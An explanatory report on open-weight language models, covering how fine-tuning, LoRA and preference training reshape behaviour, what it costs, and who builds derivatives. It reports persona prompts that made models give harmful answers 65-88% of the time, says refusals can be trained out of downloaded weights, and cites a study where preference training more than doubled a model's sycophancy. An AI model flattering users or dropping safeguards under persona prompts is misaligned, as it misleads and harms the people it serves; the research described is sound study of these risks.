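# Open-weight AI models and who gets to shape their behaviour

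## What is an open-weight model, and what does fine-tuning change?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and train it further. The term is mostly used for language models, which take in text and produce text, like the ones behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Well-known examples include Llama from Meta, Gemma from Google and Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others can run on a personal device. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) states that most of the capable ones were Chinese by September 2026.

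Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. A modifier is anyone who fine-tunes a model that someone else made. The altered model is a derivative, and the chain of parent models behind it is its lineage. Most modifiers presumably have ordinary reasons. For example, a firm may want a model that handles its paperwork and keeps its data on its own premises. But fine-tuning can also change the opinions in a model's answers and the subjects it avoids, and the original developer may never find out.

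### From text prediction to assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. Its developer splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model's penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce this penalty, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. The procedure has no explicit goal of making the model answer questions or be polite. This first phase is called pretraining, and it produces a base model.

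Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example of the whole process because the institute published nearly everything about it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smaller version has seven billion weights and was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of material such as web pages, academic PDFs and computer code. The team then trained it on 100 billion tokens of selected material heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, followed by 50 billion tokens that included many long documents. They deliberately put some instructions with answers in the 100-billion-token batch, so even this base model was not trained only on material from the web.

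Post-training is everything after that, and much of an assistant's manner comes from it. For the chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, the team first used 2,152,112 prompts with example answers, of which about 110,000 dealt with safety. They then used 259,922 prompts that each had a better and a worse answer, and finally ran reinforcement learning on chat, mathematics and code. For the larger, 32-billion-weight reasoning model in the same family, pretraining took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

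*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) calls a model "open-weight" if its weights are available on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, whatever the licence and however little else the developer discloses. "Open-source" requires more than that, but people disagree about how much more. Ettinger and colleagues prefer the term "fully open" for a release that includes the training data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Few developers release this much. Alibaba, for example, published the assistant version of Qwen 3 32B without its base model, so outsiders cannot use model diffing, which compares a model before and after fine-tuning to find what changed. *Represented but misread* (2026) could follow three base models through each stage of post-training only because their developers had released a checkpoint after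 each stage.

### One question, many voices

Suppose someone types "What is the capital of France?" into a base model. Teaching notes in Calvin University's *Training Pipeline* list four plausible continuations:

- four quiz options, with Paris as option A
- more questions, about the capitals of England, Belgium and Italy
- the sentence "The capital of France is Paris."
- the single word "Paris"

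All four are reasonable predictions. In a geography worksheet, one question usually follows another. Lecturers at the University of Washington (2026) show a stranger case, in which a base model continues "What is 2+2?" with "Four", a remark that the number becomes 0 when you differentiate it, and then a passage in Chinese about how fast one would have to travel to catch up with light.

A person looks at the four continuations and picks the full sentence. The simplest next step is to train the model on that sentence, which makes it more probable. After many thousands of such choices, the model writes by default as a helpful speaker who uses full sentences, though anyone can still get the quizmaster by setting up the right context.

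*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) turns this picture into a general account. A base model can simulate many characters, because predicting what people write requires some model of the people. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant. Evidence for this account comes from 2021, when researchers got a rudimentary assistant without post-training by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at the AI company Anthropic, say they are unsure how complete the account is.

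There is some evidence inside the models that a base model already distinguishes the characters a fine-tuned model can play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three open-weight models to play 275 roles and recorded the models' activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. In all three models, the main direction along which the roles differed ran from characters such as the bard to ones such as the reviewer and the consultant, with the default Assistant close to the reviewer and consultant end. When the researchers fed the same answers through the base version of one model, Gemma 2 27B, they found nearly the same directions. This doesn't show that the base model would play the characters equally well unprompted.

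The models' default behaviour is also easier to override than it looks. When Lu and colleagues used prompts that assigned the models a persona likely to go along with harmful requests, between 65.3% and 88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the persona.

The capital of France is uncontroversially Paris, but a model asked for the capital of Israel could give a fluent, polite answer that names Jerusalem, explains that many states dispute the city's status, or declines to discuss the matter. The answer depends on the model's behavioural frame, meaning the persona, values, loyalties and forbidden topics that training or instructions give it.

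A disposition is a model's stable tendency to respond in a certain way across many situations, such as replying in one plain sentence whether the subject is France or boiled eggs. The wording can vary. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives the example of a person who writes formally at work and casually to friends while holding the same values. A slant that appears across a hundred differently worded questions is therefore a disposition, but a single odd answer about Jerusalem is little evidence of one.

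Developers do not choose every behaviour that fine-tuning produces. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B goes along with a user's mistaken view. The rate more than doubled after a training stage that taught the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, though the data for that stage had no obvious connection to flattery. The rate stayed up through the reinforcement learning that followed.

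### Ways to impose a frame

The least invasive way to shape a model's behaviour is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions given to the model before the user speaks. The operator, whoever sets the model up for others to use, writes these instructions and could require the model to always call Jerusalem's status unresolved. This doesn't change the weights, and the effect ends when the instructions are removed. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on shaping models' personalities, says prompting "gets shockingly far, but not stable".

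Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The modifier writes prompts together with the answers the model ought to give, and training proceeds as in pretraining, except that the penalty is usually computed on the answer alone. A variant called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. A model stores many of its weights in large grids. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, and LoRA represents the change to it as the product of two thin grids. If these are 16 numbers wide, together they hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the original.

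Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. In the commonest method, direct preference optimisation, the penalty is

loss = −log σ( β × [ Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected) ] )

where Δ is the rise in an answer's log-probability since this training began, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The penalty falls as the gap between the two answers widens. What the model picks up is therefore whatever separates them, intended or not. Ettinger and colleagues saw this with length. Their chosen answers tended to be longer, which makes a model wordy, so in the chat data they capped the difference at 100 tokens. They also found that pairs of uniformly good answers taught the model little, and they had to make the rejected ones worse on purpose.

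In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely, so nobody has to write example answers. The scorer may be a program that checks a sum or a reward model, which is a model trained to score another model's answers. The score can represent anything the person modifying the model cares about, including how much an answer is predicted to change a listener's mind.

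Further pretraining doesn't require any dialogue. The person modifying the model resumes training it to predict the next token, using documents selected or written for the purpose. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training had included no example of it doing so. Text about an assistant can therefore change how a model behaves, and someone checking only example conversations would miss it.

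Developers can combine preference training with supervised fine-tuning. *Open Character Training* (2025) started from the assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B and gave them eleven personas. For each persona, the researchers wrote a constitution by hand, describing the character's traits and values. They trained the models on preference pairs generated from the constitution, then fine-tuned them on text in which the model reflects on its own character. The researchers could train directly over the existing assistant behaviour.

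Someone with the weights can also alter the model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. Lu and colleagues used this to hold models near the Assistant end of their axis, which cut harmful answers to persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. They also told Qwen 3 32B to be an economist and asked where it came from. It named Alibaba until they pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, and then it said it was born in São Paulo.

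Every method except writing a system prompt requires access to the weights, but the company that holds them may not be the one that wants the change.

### Downloaded weights, a paid service and a chat window

| | Chat interface | Company's fine-tuning service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the actor can change | Instructions within a conversation or account | Weights, by the methods the company sells | Anything, including activations |
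| Who can screen the training data | No training takes place | The company | Only the modifier |
| Who can watch the use | The company | The company | Whoever runs the computers |
| Who can withdraw access | The company | The company | Nobody, for copies already made |

A fine-tuning service lets a customer change a model without having a copy of it. The customer uploads data, the company trains a private version, and the customer sends questions to that version over the internet. OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples. OpenAI also sells preference training, and its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes training in which the customer supplies the grader that scores each answer.

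The company can intervene at several points. Microsoft screens the training data on its own service and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories and blocks it if too many answers in any one category fail. One category is propaganda, which OpenAI defines as praise or assistance for ideology that violates its policies. That test would probably block a model that recruits for a terrorist group, but a model that mildly favours one party's tax plans might well pass.

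The company can also stop offering fine-tuning. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired products, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running only until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. At the time of OpenAI's announcement, business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services, according to the software firm Tessl.

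These checks disappear once the weights are downloaded. No one reviews the fine-tuning data unless whoever modifies the model does, and they can train out refusals that the developer trained in. Some oversight can survive because large models need a lot of hardware and many people rent it, so a cloud provider or hosting firm can cut a customer off. But that firm is not the developer and may not know which model the customer's version was built from or how it was changed, and the customer can take the same file elsewhere.

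A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Each download is a complete copy that works without contacting its source, so, as Hedlin puts it, there is no "kill switch". Deleting the original page stops new downloads there but does not affect copies on private machines or other sites. The developer also has no list of who holds copies. Lambert and Brand point out that a large deployment can show up in the public statistics as a single download if its owner fetches the model once and then runs it locally. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, which it could enforce because those models ran on its own service. It has no way to set such a date for GPT-OSS, a family of models whose weights it has published.

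## How much data, computing power and money does it take to change a model's behaviour?

At late-2026 prices, training an eight-billion-weight model on a thousand example answers costs less than a dollar in rented computing, while keeping the resulting model online for a month can cost thousands of dollars. Training costs so little that its price rarely determines who can change a model. Collecting data, testing and serving users cost more.

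### How LoRA works

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that the change it makes to a grid of weights is much simpler than the grid itself, so a compressed version of the change might do the same job. For each grid W, the modifier trains two thin grids, A and B, and the model then computes with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank, r, is the width of the thin grids, and α is a fixed number that sets how strongly the add-on counts. For the 4,096 by 4,096 grid described earlier, a rank of 16 gives B 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The modifier therefore trains about 0.8% as many numbers as W holds. Multiplying B by A gives a full 4,096 by 4,096 grid, so the add-on can shift every weight in W, though only in fairly simple patterns.

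Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. For each batch of examples, the training program computes the penalty and adjusts A and B to reduce it, while W stays fixed. Afterwards the modifier can keep A and B in a separate file, or add BA to W so that the altered model runs exactly as fast as the original.

Hu and colleagues tried this on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and with a rank of 4 on some of the grids, the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred variants would take about 354 gigabytes in total, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. One server can therefore hold a single copy of a model and dozens of personas for it.

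### Counting the operations

As a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token. *LoRA Without Regret*, a research post from Thinking Machines, a company that sells fine-tuning, derives this number. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working backwards from the error takes two more such pairs, one to pass the error to earlier layers and one to find how the weight should change, for a total of six operations.

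Take a model with 8 billion weights and 1,000 examples of 500 tokens, which the model reads three times:

- 1,000 × 500 × 3 = 1.5 million tokens
- 6 × 8 billion × 1.5 million = 7.2 × 10^16 operations

If a data-centre chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the job takes 180 seconds. A badly configured job might run at a third of that assumed speed and take nine minutes, which is still very little time. LoRA skips most of the third pair because W doesn't change, so it needs slightly more than two thirds as many operations and takes about two minutes at the original speed.

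Pretraining takes far more computing power. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) lists about 7.5 × 10^23 operations for Llama 3.1 8B, roughly ten million times as many as the fine-tuning job above. The same chip would need 59 years to perform them. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the benefit of that computing for free.

### Why memory becomes the limit

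Training a model with 70 billion weights on the same examples takes 6.3 × 10^17 operations. One chip could do these in only 26 minutes, but the model is too large to fit on it.

Full fine-tuning with the usual training algorithm stores four numbers for every weight: the weight itself, its latest correction and two running averages of past corrections. At four bytes per number, a 70-billion-weight model needs 1,120 gigabytes. An H100, a widely used data-centre chip from Nvidia, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the modifier needs at least 14 of them, before counting the intermediate numbers the model computes. Even the 8-billion-weight model needs 128 gigabytes and doesn't fit on one H100.

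LoRA removes most of this, because only A and B need the extra numbers. The frozen weights can be kept in memory at two bytes each, or 16 gigabytes for the smaller model. Going by Thinking Machines' count for Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-16 add-on for all its grids has about 44 million numbers, which take less than one gigabyte to train. Training can fit on a 24-gigabyte gaming card if the examples are short. The 70-billion-weight model still needs 140 gigabytes for its frozen weights, which requires two H100s or one newer chip with more memory.

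### What the training costs

Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists an H100 at $4.39 an hour and an RTX 4090, a gaming card, at $0.89. Three minutes on the H100 cost 22 cents. With LoRA, the 70-billion-weight job takes about 18 minutes of H100 time and costs $1.28. Fully fine-tuning that model is more awkward than expensive. It needs a cluster of sixteen H100s, which costs about $77 for an hour, and most of that hour would go on loading the model and setting up.

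Prices vary between providers, and they have gone up. Fireworks AI charges $8.00 an hour for an H100. An older copy of Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists the H200, a chip with more memory, at $3.99 an hour, and Runpod now charges $5.29. Even if prices rose tenfold, a job that costs 22 cents would cost only $2.20.

A modifier who doesn't want to manage chips can pay by the token. The table uses the LoRA training prices from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*. The last column gives the cost of training on the 1.5 million tokens from the example above.

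| Model | Weights | Weights used per token | Price per million training tokens | Cost of the example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | $0.44 | $0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 5 billion | $0.737 | $1.11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | $4.103 | $6.15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | $14.58 | $21.87 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $32.00 | $48.00 |

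GPT-OSS-120B is cheaper than a model a quarter of its size because it is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the weights for each token. Thinking Machines retired its 70-billion-weight Llama models in June 2026, but Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* still includes one. Some services also have a minimum charge. Together AI has one for each job, according to its competitor Runpod, so a very small job can cost more than the price of its tokens.

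A company that fine-tunes a model for a paying customer doesn't always keep control of the result. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for the university's researchers, explains that Together AI gives customers the LoRA file when training finishes, and that they can run it on their own machines. Together AI can inspect the training data, but it can't take the file back.

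### How many examples are enough?

The answer depends on how much the model has to learn. In the best-known early result, LIMA (2023), Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 carefully chosen examples to turn a 65-billion-weight Llama model into a capable chat assistant. They argued that a model gets almost all its knowledge from pretraining and needs only a few examples to learn what style to answer in.

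Later work suggests that this holds for manner and even opinion, and that 1,000 examples may be more than necessary. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained a model on only 50 to 200 examples, four times each, and shifted its answers on subjects the examples never mentioned. Broad competence takes much more data. Olmo 3's developers trained its chat version on more than two million example answers because they wanted it to be good at mathematics, code, safety and ordinary conversation.

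A study may use more examples than it needs. Hackenburg and colleagues used 100,000 to make base models conversational, but they wanted to train every model the same way and weren't looking for the minimum. A large dataset may also have little effect. When they fine-tuned two Llama models on 9,000 of their most persuasive dialogues, the models did not become significantly more persuasive, whereas using a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations did help.

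Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found that LoRA did substantially worse than full fine-tuning at programming and mathematics, with about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs or 20 billion tokens of plain text. It also did less damage to the model's other abilities. Thinking Machines later tried ranks from 1 to 512 and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as the add-on covered all the layers. They found that LoRA works less well when applied only to the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to each other, as Hu and colleagues had done.

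A rough calculation helps reconcile the two results. Thinking Machines cites research in which networks could store about two bits of information per weight, and estimates that memorising a typical dataset takes about one bit per token. The thousand examples contain 500,000 tokens, so memorising them would take about 500,000 bits. A rank-16 add-on for Llama 3.1 8B could hold about 88 million bits, but twenty billion tokens would require over 200 times that. By these estimates, which are only good to an order of magnitude, LoRA can comfortably handle a persona or a set of political opinions. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, saw a similar pattern when it trained models to write up medical consultations. At 30,000 examples, ranks of 8 and above kept up with full fine-tuning, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind.

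The data is also cheap if another model writes the examples. Graham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 write the answers for most of their datasets, then checked them by hand. At Fireworks AI's prices, generating a thousand 500-token answers with Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost $5, which is more than training the small model on them.

### What stays expensive

Data from real people is expensive because they usually have to be paid for their time. The conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study lasted nine minutes on average. If that also held for the 56,283 used to train the reward model, they took about 8,400 hours. At an illustrative $12 an hour, that is roughly $100,000, before the cost of recruiting people and designing the study. Someone modifying a model could use a model to simulate the listeners instead, but would then know only what persuades a model.

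With reinforcement learning, the expense comes instead from having the model write out every attempt. One Thinking Machines experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. If an attempt runs to 1,000 tokens, generating and training on them all would cost about $330 with Qwen3-8B at the company's prices. LoRA works very well for reinforcement learning, and Thinking Machines matched full fine-tuning with it even at rank 1, since each attempt gives the model only about one bit of information, roughly whether it succeeded.

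Larger runs cost far more. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 5.3 million attempts to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. Assuming 5,000 tokens per attempt, a run of that size would cost about $210,000 at Thinking Machines' price for DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from the same family. OpenAI bills by time for its own version of the method, and its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* gives a price of $100 per hour of training for o4-mini.

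Testing can easily use more computing than training. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, made left-leaning and right-leaning versions of a small Llama model with LoRA, and of GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service. To measure the slant, they gave these four models and the two originals 105 prompts, repeating each prompt 105 times per model, for 66,150 answers in total. The analysis took about 40 hours of chip time and less than $10 in fees to OpenAI. Even if all 40 hours were on an H100, they would cost only $176 at Runpod's price. Writing the prompts and having eight experts and peers review them probably cost more.

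Someone then has to run the model. Together AI's *Pricing* puts one H100 running continuously at about $132 a day, or $3,950 a month, around 18,000 times the cost of the three-minute training job. A modifier can reduce this by switching the chip off when nobody is using it. Some providers charge by the token. Fireworks AI charges $0.60 per million tokens of output from the unmodified GPT-OSS-120B, so a million conversations in which the model writes 1,000 tokens each would cost $600, plus a smaller charge for reading the users' messages. A derivative may cost more, since the provider might have to reserve chips for it. The persuasion method that worked for Hackenburg and colleagues also raises the cost, because the model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn and the reward model picked one.

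The largest open-weight models are cheap to fine-tune only because a service spreads the cost of the hardware over many customers. At two bytes per weight, Kimi-K3.1-Pro takes up 5.6 terabytes. Just holding it in memory would require 20 of the largest chips that Runpod rents, at about $216 an hour or $155,000 a month. Storing the weights less precisely would reduce the cost, but it would still be far more than a hobbyist could afford.

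### Who is still priced out?

Almost anyone can afford to change a model's tone, persona or opinions. A student with a gaming graphics card can do it at home, and a local political party or small company would spend more on one day of an employee's time than on the training. They don't need much expertise either. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* is a free guide to reproducing Thinking Machines' results with free software. But they may not be able to tell whether the model has changed in the way they wanted, or whether anything else has changed too.

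Cost still matters to small groups that want to make a model measurably more persuasive or to run one of the largest models privately. Paying thousands of people to talk to a model is realistic for a national campaign or a large company, but probably not for a volunteer group. Governments can afford everything described here. An individual without a budget can still reach a large audience by publishing a modified model, because the people who download it pay to run it.

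## Who adapts open-weight models, and whose models do they start from?

Hugging Face is the nearest thing to a register of who fine-tunes open-weight models, because people can publish their modified models there and name the model they started from. By late November 2026 the site had more than three million public models, and over 170,000 of them were derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen. These figures come from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

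### How the ATOM Report counts

The ATOM Report, which Lambert and Brand published in April 2026, tracks about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. It leaves out image generators and the small models that only sort or search text.

Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files on Hugging Face as a download, whether it comes from a person or from a script that fetches the same model every night. By March 2026 the total had reached 2.04 billion, six times the 339 million of a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion, American ones for 723 million and European ones for 163 million. Lambert and Brand also report over 3 billion downloads for the same models and don't explain the difference, so the total is only a rough guide.

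Models with fewer than 10 billion weights made up about three quarters of the downloads, and those with 7 to 9 billion made up a third. A student can fine-tune a model of this size at home for less than a dollar. Qwen leads among the small models with 44% of downloads, but DeepSeek has 47% of downloads of models with more than 250 billion weights.

Lambert and Brand count derivatives using a label that names an uploaded model's parent. They include an upload if it has had more than five downloads and its parent is one of their 1,500 models. They exclude copies of a model that have only been converted to another file format for use on personal computers. A burst of spam in June 2024 still passed these filters.

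On this count, the French company Mistral was the most common parent in December 2023, with 57% of new derivatives. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%, while Qwen's rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Modifiers have therefore changed their preferred parent twice in little more than two years, but at each point a large share of them used the same one. The 69% may slightly overstate Qwen's usual share, since Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand put its share since May 2025 at 40% or more.

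### Newer figures, and why they disagree

Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in its spring report, or over 200,000 if every model tagged "Qwen" is included. By August the narrower count was 151,448, according to the company's summer report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives, and the ratio in the quoted passage puts Meta's at about 58,000. Qwen was gaining 180 to 210 derivatives a day. The rise to 170,000 by the end of November implies at least 150 a day since August, so the growth has not depended on one popular release.

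Alibaba's own numbers are much higher. In August it told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives and over 3 billion downloads in six months. The Russian technology site iXBT reported that Hugging Face had recorded 2.045 billion Qwen downloads since the start of the year (Darth Sahara, 2026). The difference may come from downloads on other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, which Hugging Face doesn't count. Qwen is well ahead on either count, since Hugging Face recorded 418 million downloads of Google's models in the same year and 227 million of Meta's.

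### What the counts miss

Private models are probably the biggest gap in the public record. A business that fine-tunes a model to write in its brand's voice has no reason to upload the result, and neither does a campaign, a covert operation or a customer who trains a model through a paid service. Nobody has a good estimate of how many such models exist, and they could easily outnumber the public ones.

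Download counts can understate or overstate how much a model is used. They miss most of the use of a company's private copy, but they include repeated downloads by automated software, which can fetch the same model thousands of times. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for running models, whose automatic tests download OPT-125M, a tiny old model from Meta that hardly anyone uses. By May 2026, Lambert and Brand's list of the most downloaded models included a two-billion-weight Qwen model with 206.8 million downloads, and it's hard to believe that people made most of them.

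One way to check download counts is to compare them with how much text each model processes. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models, publishes such figures. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of the traffic among the leading open models there and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%, while Meta, still second in total downloads, had none. Lambert and Brand nevertheless think the two measures show the same broad trends. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but rejected it because its users are a limited group and its figures overrepresent models that people can't easily reach elsewhere. Chinese models lead on both measures, so that result is fairly safe, but neither measure is good enough to rank individual companies by use.

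Modifiers can also leave the parent label blank or enter the wrong model. Undocumented parentage is common enough that outsiders have developed ways to trace it, and Longpre and colleagues hired annotators partly because the site's records often lacked such details. If modifiers omit the label equally often across model families, the missing labels would lower the totals without changing Qwen's share much, but nobody has shown that they do.

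AI agents also create some derivatives. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网. Repositories include datasets and small applications as well as models, so the share for derivatives alone could be higher or lower.

### Hobbyists, repackagers and researchers

Longpre and colleagues have the best evidence on who modifies open-weight models. They obtained Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025 and studied 851,000 models of all kinds. To limit the effect of automated software, they counted at most one download per user per day. For many of their results, they also excluded downloads made more than a year after a model's creation.

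Up to 2022, companies' models received 69% of downloads. In 2025 they received 37%, slightly less than the 39% that went to models from individual users with no stated affiliation. Volunteer communities' models received another 10%, and those from universities and non-profits together received about 15%. Much of this apparent shift of influence from companies to hobbyists has little to do with chatbots. It began with Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, for which thousands of people made LoRA add-ons that imitate an artistic style. Only about a fifth of downloads in 2025 were of models that generate text.

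Many of the most successful uploaders quantise models, which means storing the weights less precisely so that a model fits on a smaller machine, or convert them for a particular program. They don't set out to change how the models behave. Three such groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Ordinary users often run these groups' copies rather than the developer's original.

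Large companies do the same thing. In the first seven months of 2026, most of the American open models with more than 100 billion weights were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's summer figures. Adaptation here includes fine-tuning, quantisation and conversion for particular hardware. Nvidia and AMD, which both make chips, released the most new models, mainly versions that run well on their own chips.

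Researchers are another large group. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models. Because authors often mention models they didn't use, and some model names have other meanings ("Solar" usually refers to the sun), Dunivin trained classifiers to identify papers whose authors had used a model, either as a tool or as an object of study.

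Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single model family, 44.0% used an open-weight one. Qwen appeared in 22.0%, Llama in 8.6% and DeepSeek in 3.0%. These figures count any use, and many researchers probably ran the model unmodified. They do show that the preference for Qwen extends beyond hobbyists who upload models.

Dunivin also asked whether scientists choose these models because they are open. After adjusting for date and field, a paper with a first or last author at a Chinese institution had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% for a paper with no visible link to China. For open-weight models from elsewhere, the chances were 15.0% for the first group and 18.5% for the second. If researchers in China cared more about openness, they should have chosen Llama and Gemma more often too. Dunivin attributes the choice to a combination of ability,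 price, language and local support, though the data can't separate these motives.

### Many modifiers, few parents

All these sources describe a very large number of people adapting a handful of models. Downloads are also concentrated. 华尔街见闻 reports that 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face receive 99.2% of the downloads, so almost nobody downloads the typical derivative.

The concentration matters because a derivative starts out with its parent's dispositions. Someone who trains Qwen on tax law has little reason to examine what it says about Taiwan. The training may change some of those answers, but only by accident. Alibaba's decisions about Qwen's post-training can therefore affect some two hundred new derivatives a day, most of them made by people who never considered those decisions. Modifiers can avoid some of these inherited dispositions by starting from a base model, if the developer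 has published one.

Alibaba doesn't control these models. It can't update them or switch them off, and developers who modify models have changed their starting point before, moving quickly away from Mistral and then from Llama. They can also remove behaviour they dislike, if they know it is there and care enough to do the work. Two companies, Cursor and Perplexity, have treated their models' origins very differently.

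### Cursor and the unnamed base

In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company that makes the AI code editor Cursor, launched Composer 2, a coding model that it presented as its own. The announcement credited the model's gains to continued pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, but did not name the model that Anysphere had started from.

A user soon found that Composer 2's internal identifier contained the string "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, then confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open model. Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, said it was a mistake not to mention Kimi from the start and that Cursor would name the base model next time.

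Robinson also said that only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. As a result, he said, Composer 2 scored very differently from Kimi on tests. If the figure is right, Cursor's training was extensive, and it had good grounds to call the coding ability partly its own. But computing power is a poor guide to where a model's other behaviour comes from. Fine-tuning can change a model's opinions with about a ten-millionth of the computing power that pretraining took. By the same logic, a company can use three times as much computing power as the original developer to teach a model to code, yet leave its answers about politics or its manner towards users largely unchanged.

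Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence, a very permissive standard licence, with one added condition. A product that uses the model or a derivative must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. Press reports at the time put Cursor's revenue at over $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is about eight times the threshold, so on its face the clause applied to Cursor.

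Cursor said that it was complying with the licence through its agreement with Fireworks AI, its hosting company. Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor and called the arrangement an authorised commercial partnership. A private agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, so Cursor may not have breached it. The clause was meant to ensure that users knew what model they were using, but they found out because someone read an identifier that Cursor had forgotten to change.

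Download counts leave out models like Composer 2. Cursor offers it only as a service, so it adds nothing to Kimi's total of derivatives on Hugging Face, even though a great many professionals use it.

### Perplexity and R1 1776

Perplexity, an American AI search company, instead advertised both the model it started from and the change it made. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 was strong at mathematics and logic, but on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre it refused to answer or repeated the Chinese government's position. In February 2025 Perplexity published a retrained version called R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

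According to Perplexity's announcement, *Open-sourcing R1 1776*, human experts first listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. The company used the list to build a classifier that recognises questions on these topics in several languages, and ran it over questions from users who had agreed to have them used for training. After removing personal information, it had 40,000 prompts. The hardest part was getting good answers, because R1 writes out its reasoning before it replies, so each example needed a sound chain of reasoning as well as a factual answer. Perplexity then fine-tuned R1 on these examples with an adapted version of Nvidia's training software.

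The computing need not have cost much. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. If the examples averaged 1,500 tokens, one pass through the data would take 1.3 × 10^19 operations, or about nine hours of H100 time at the speed assumed earlier. That would cost roughly $40, although the model is so big that the work has to be spread over many chips. The experts, the classifier and the answers must have cost far more.

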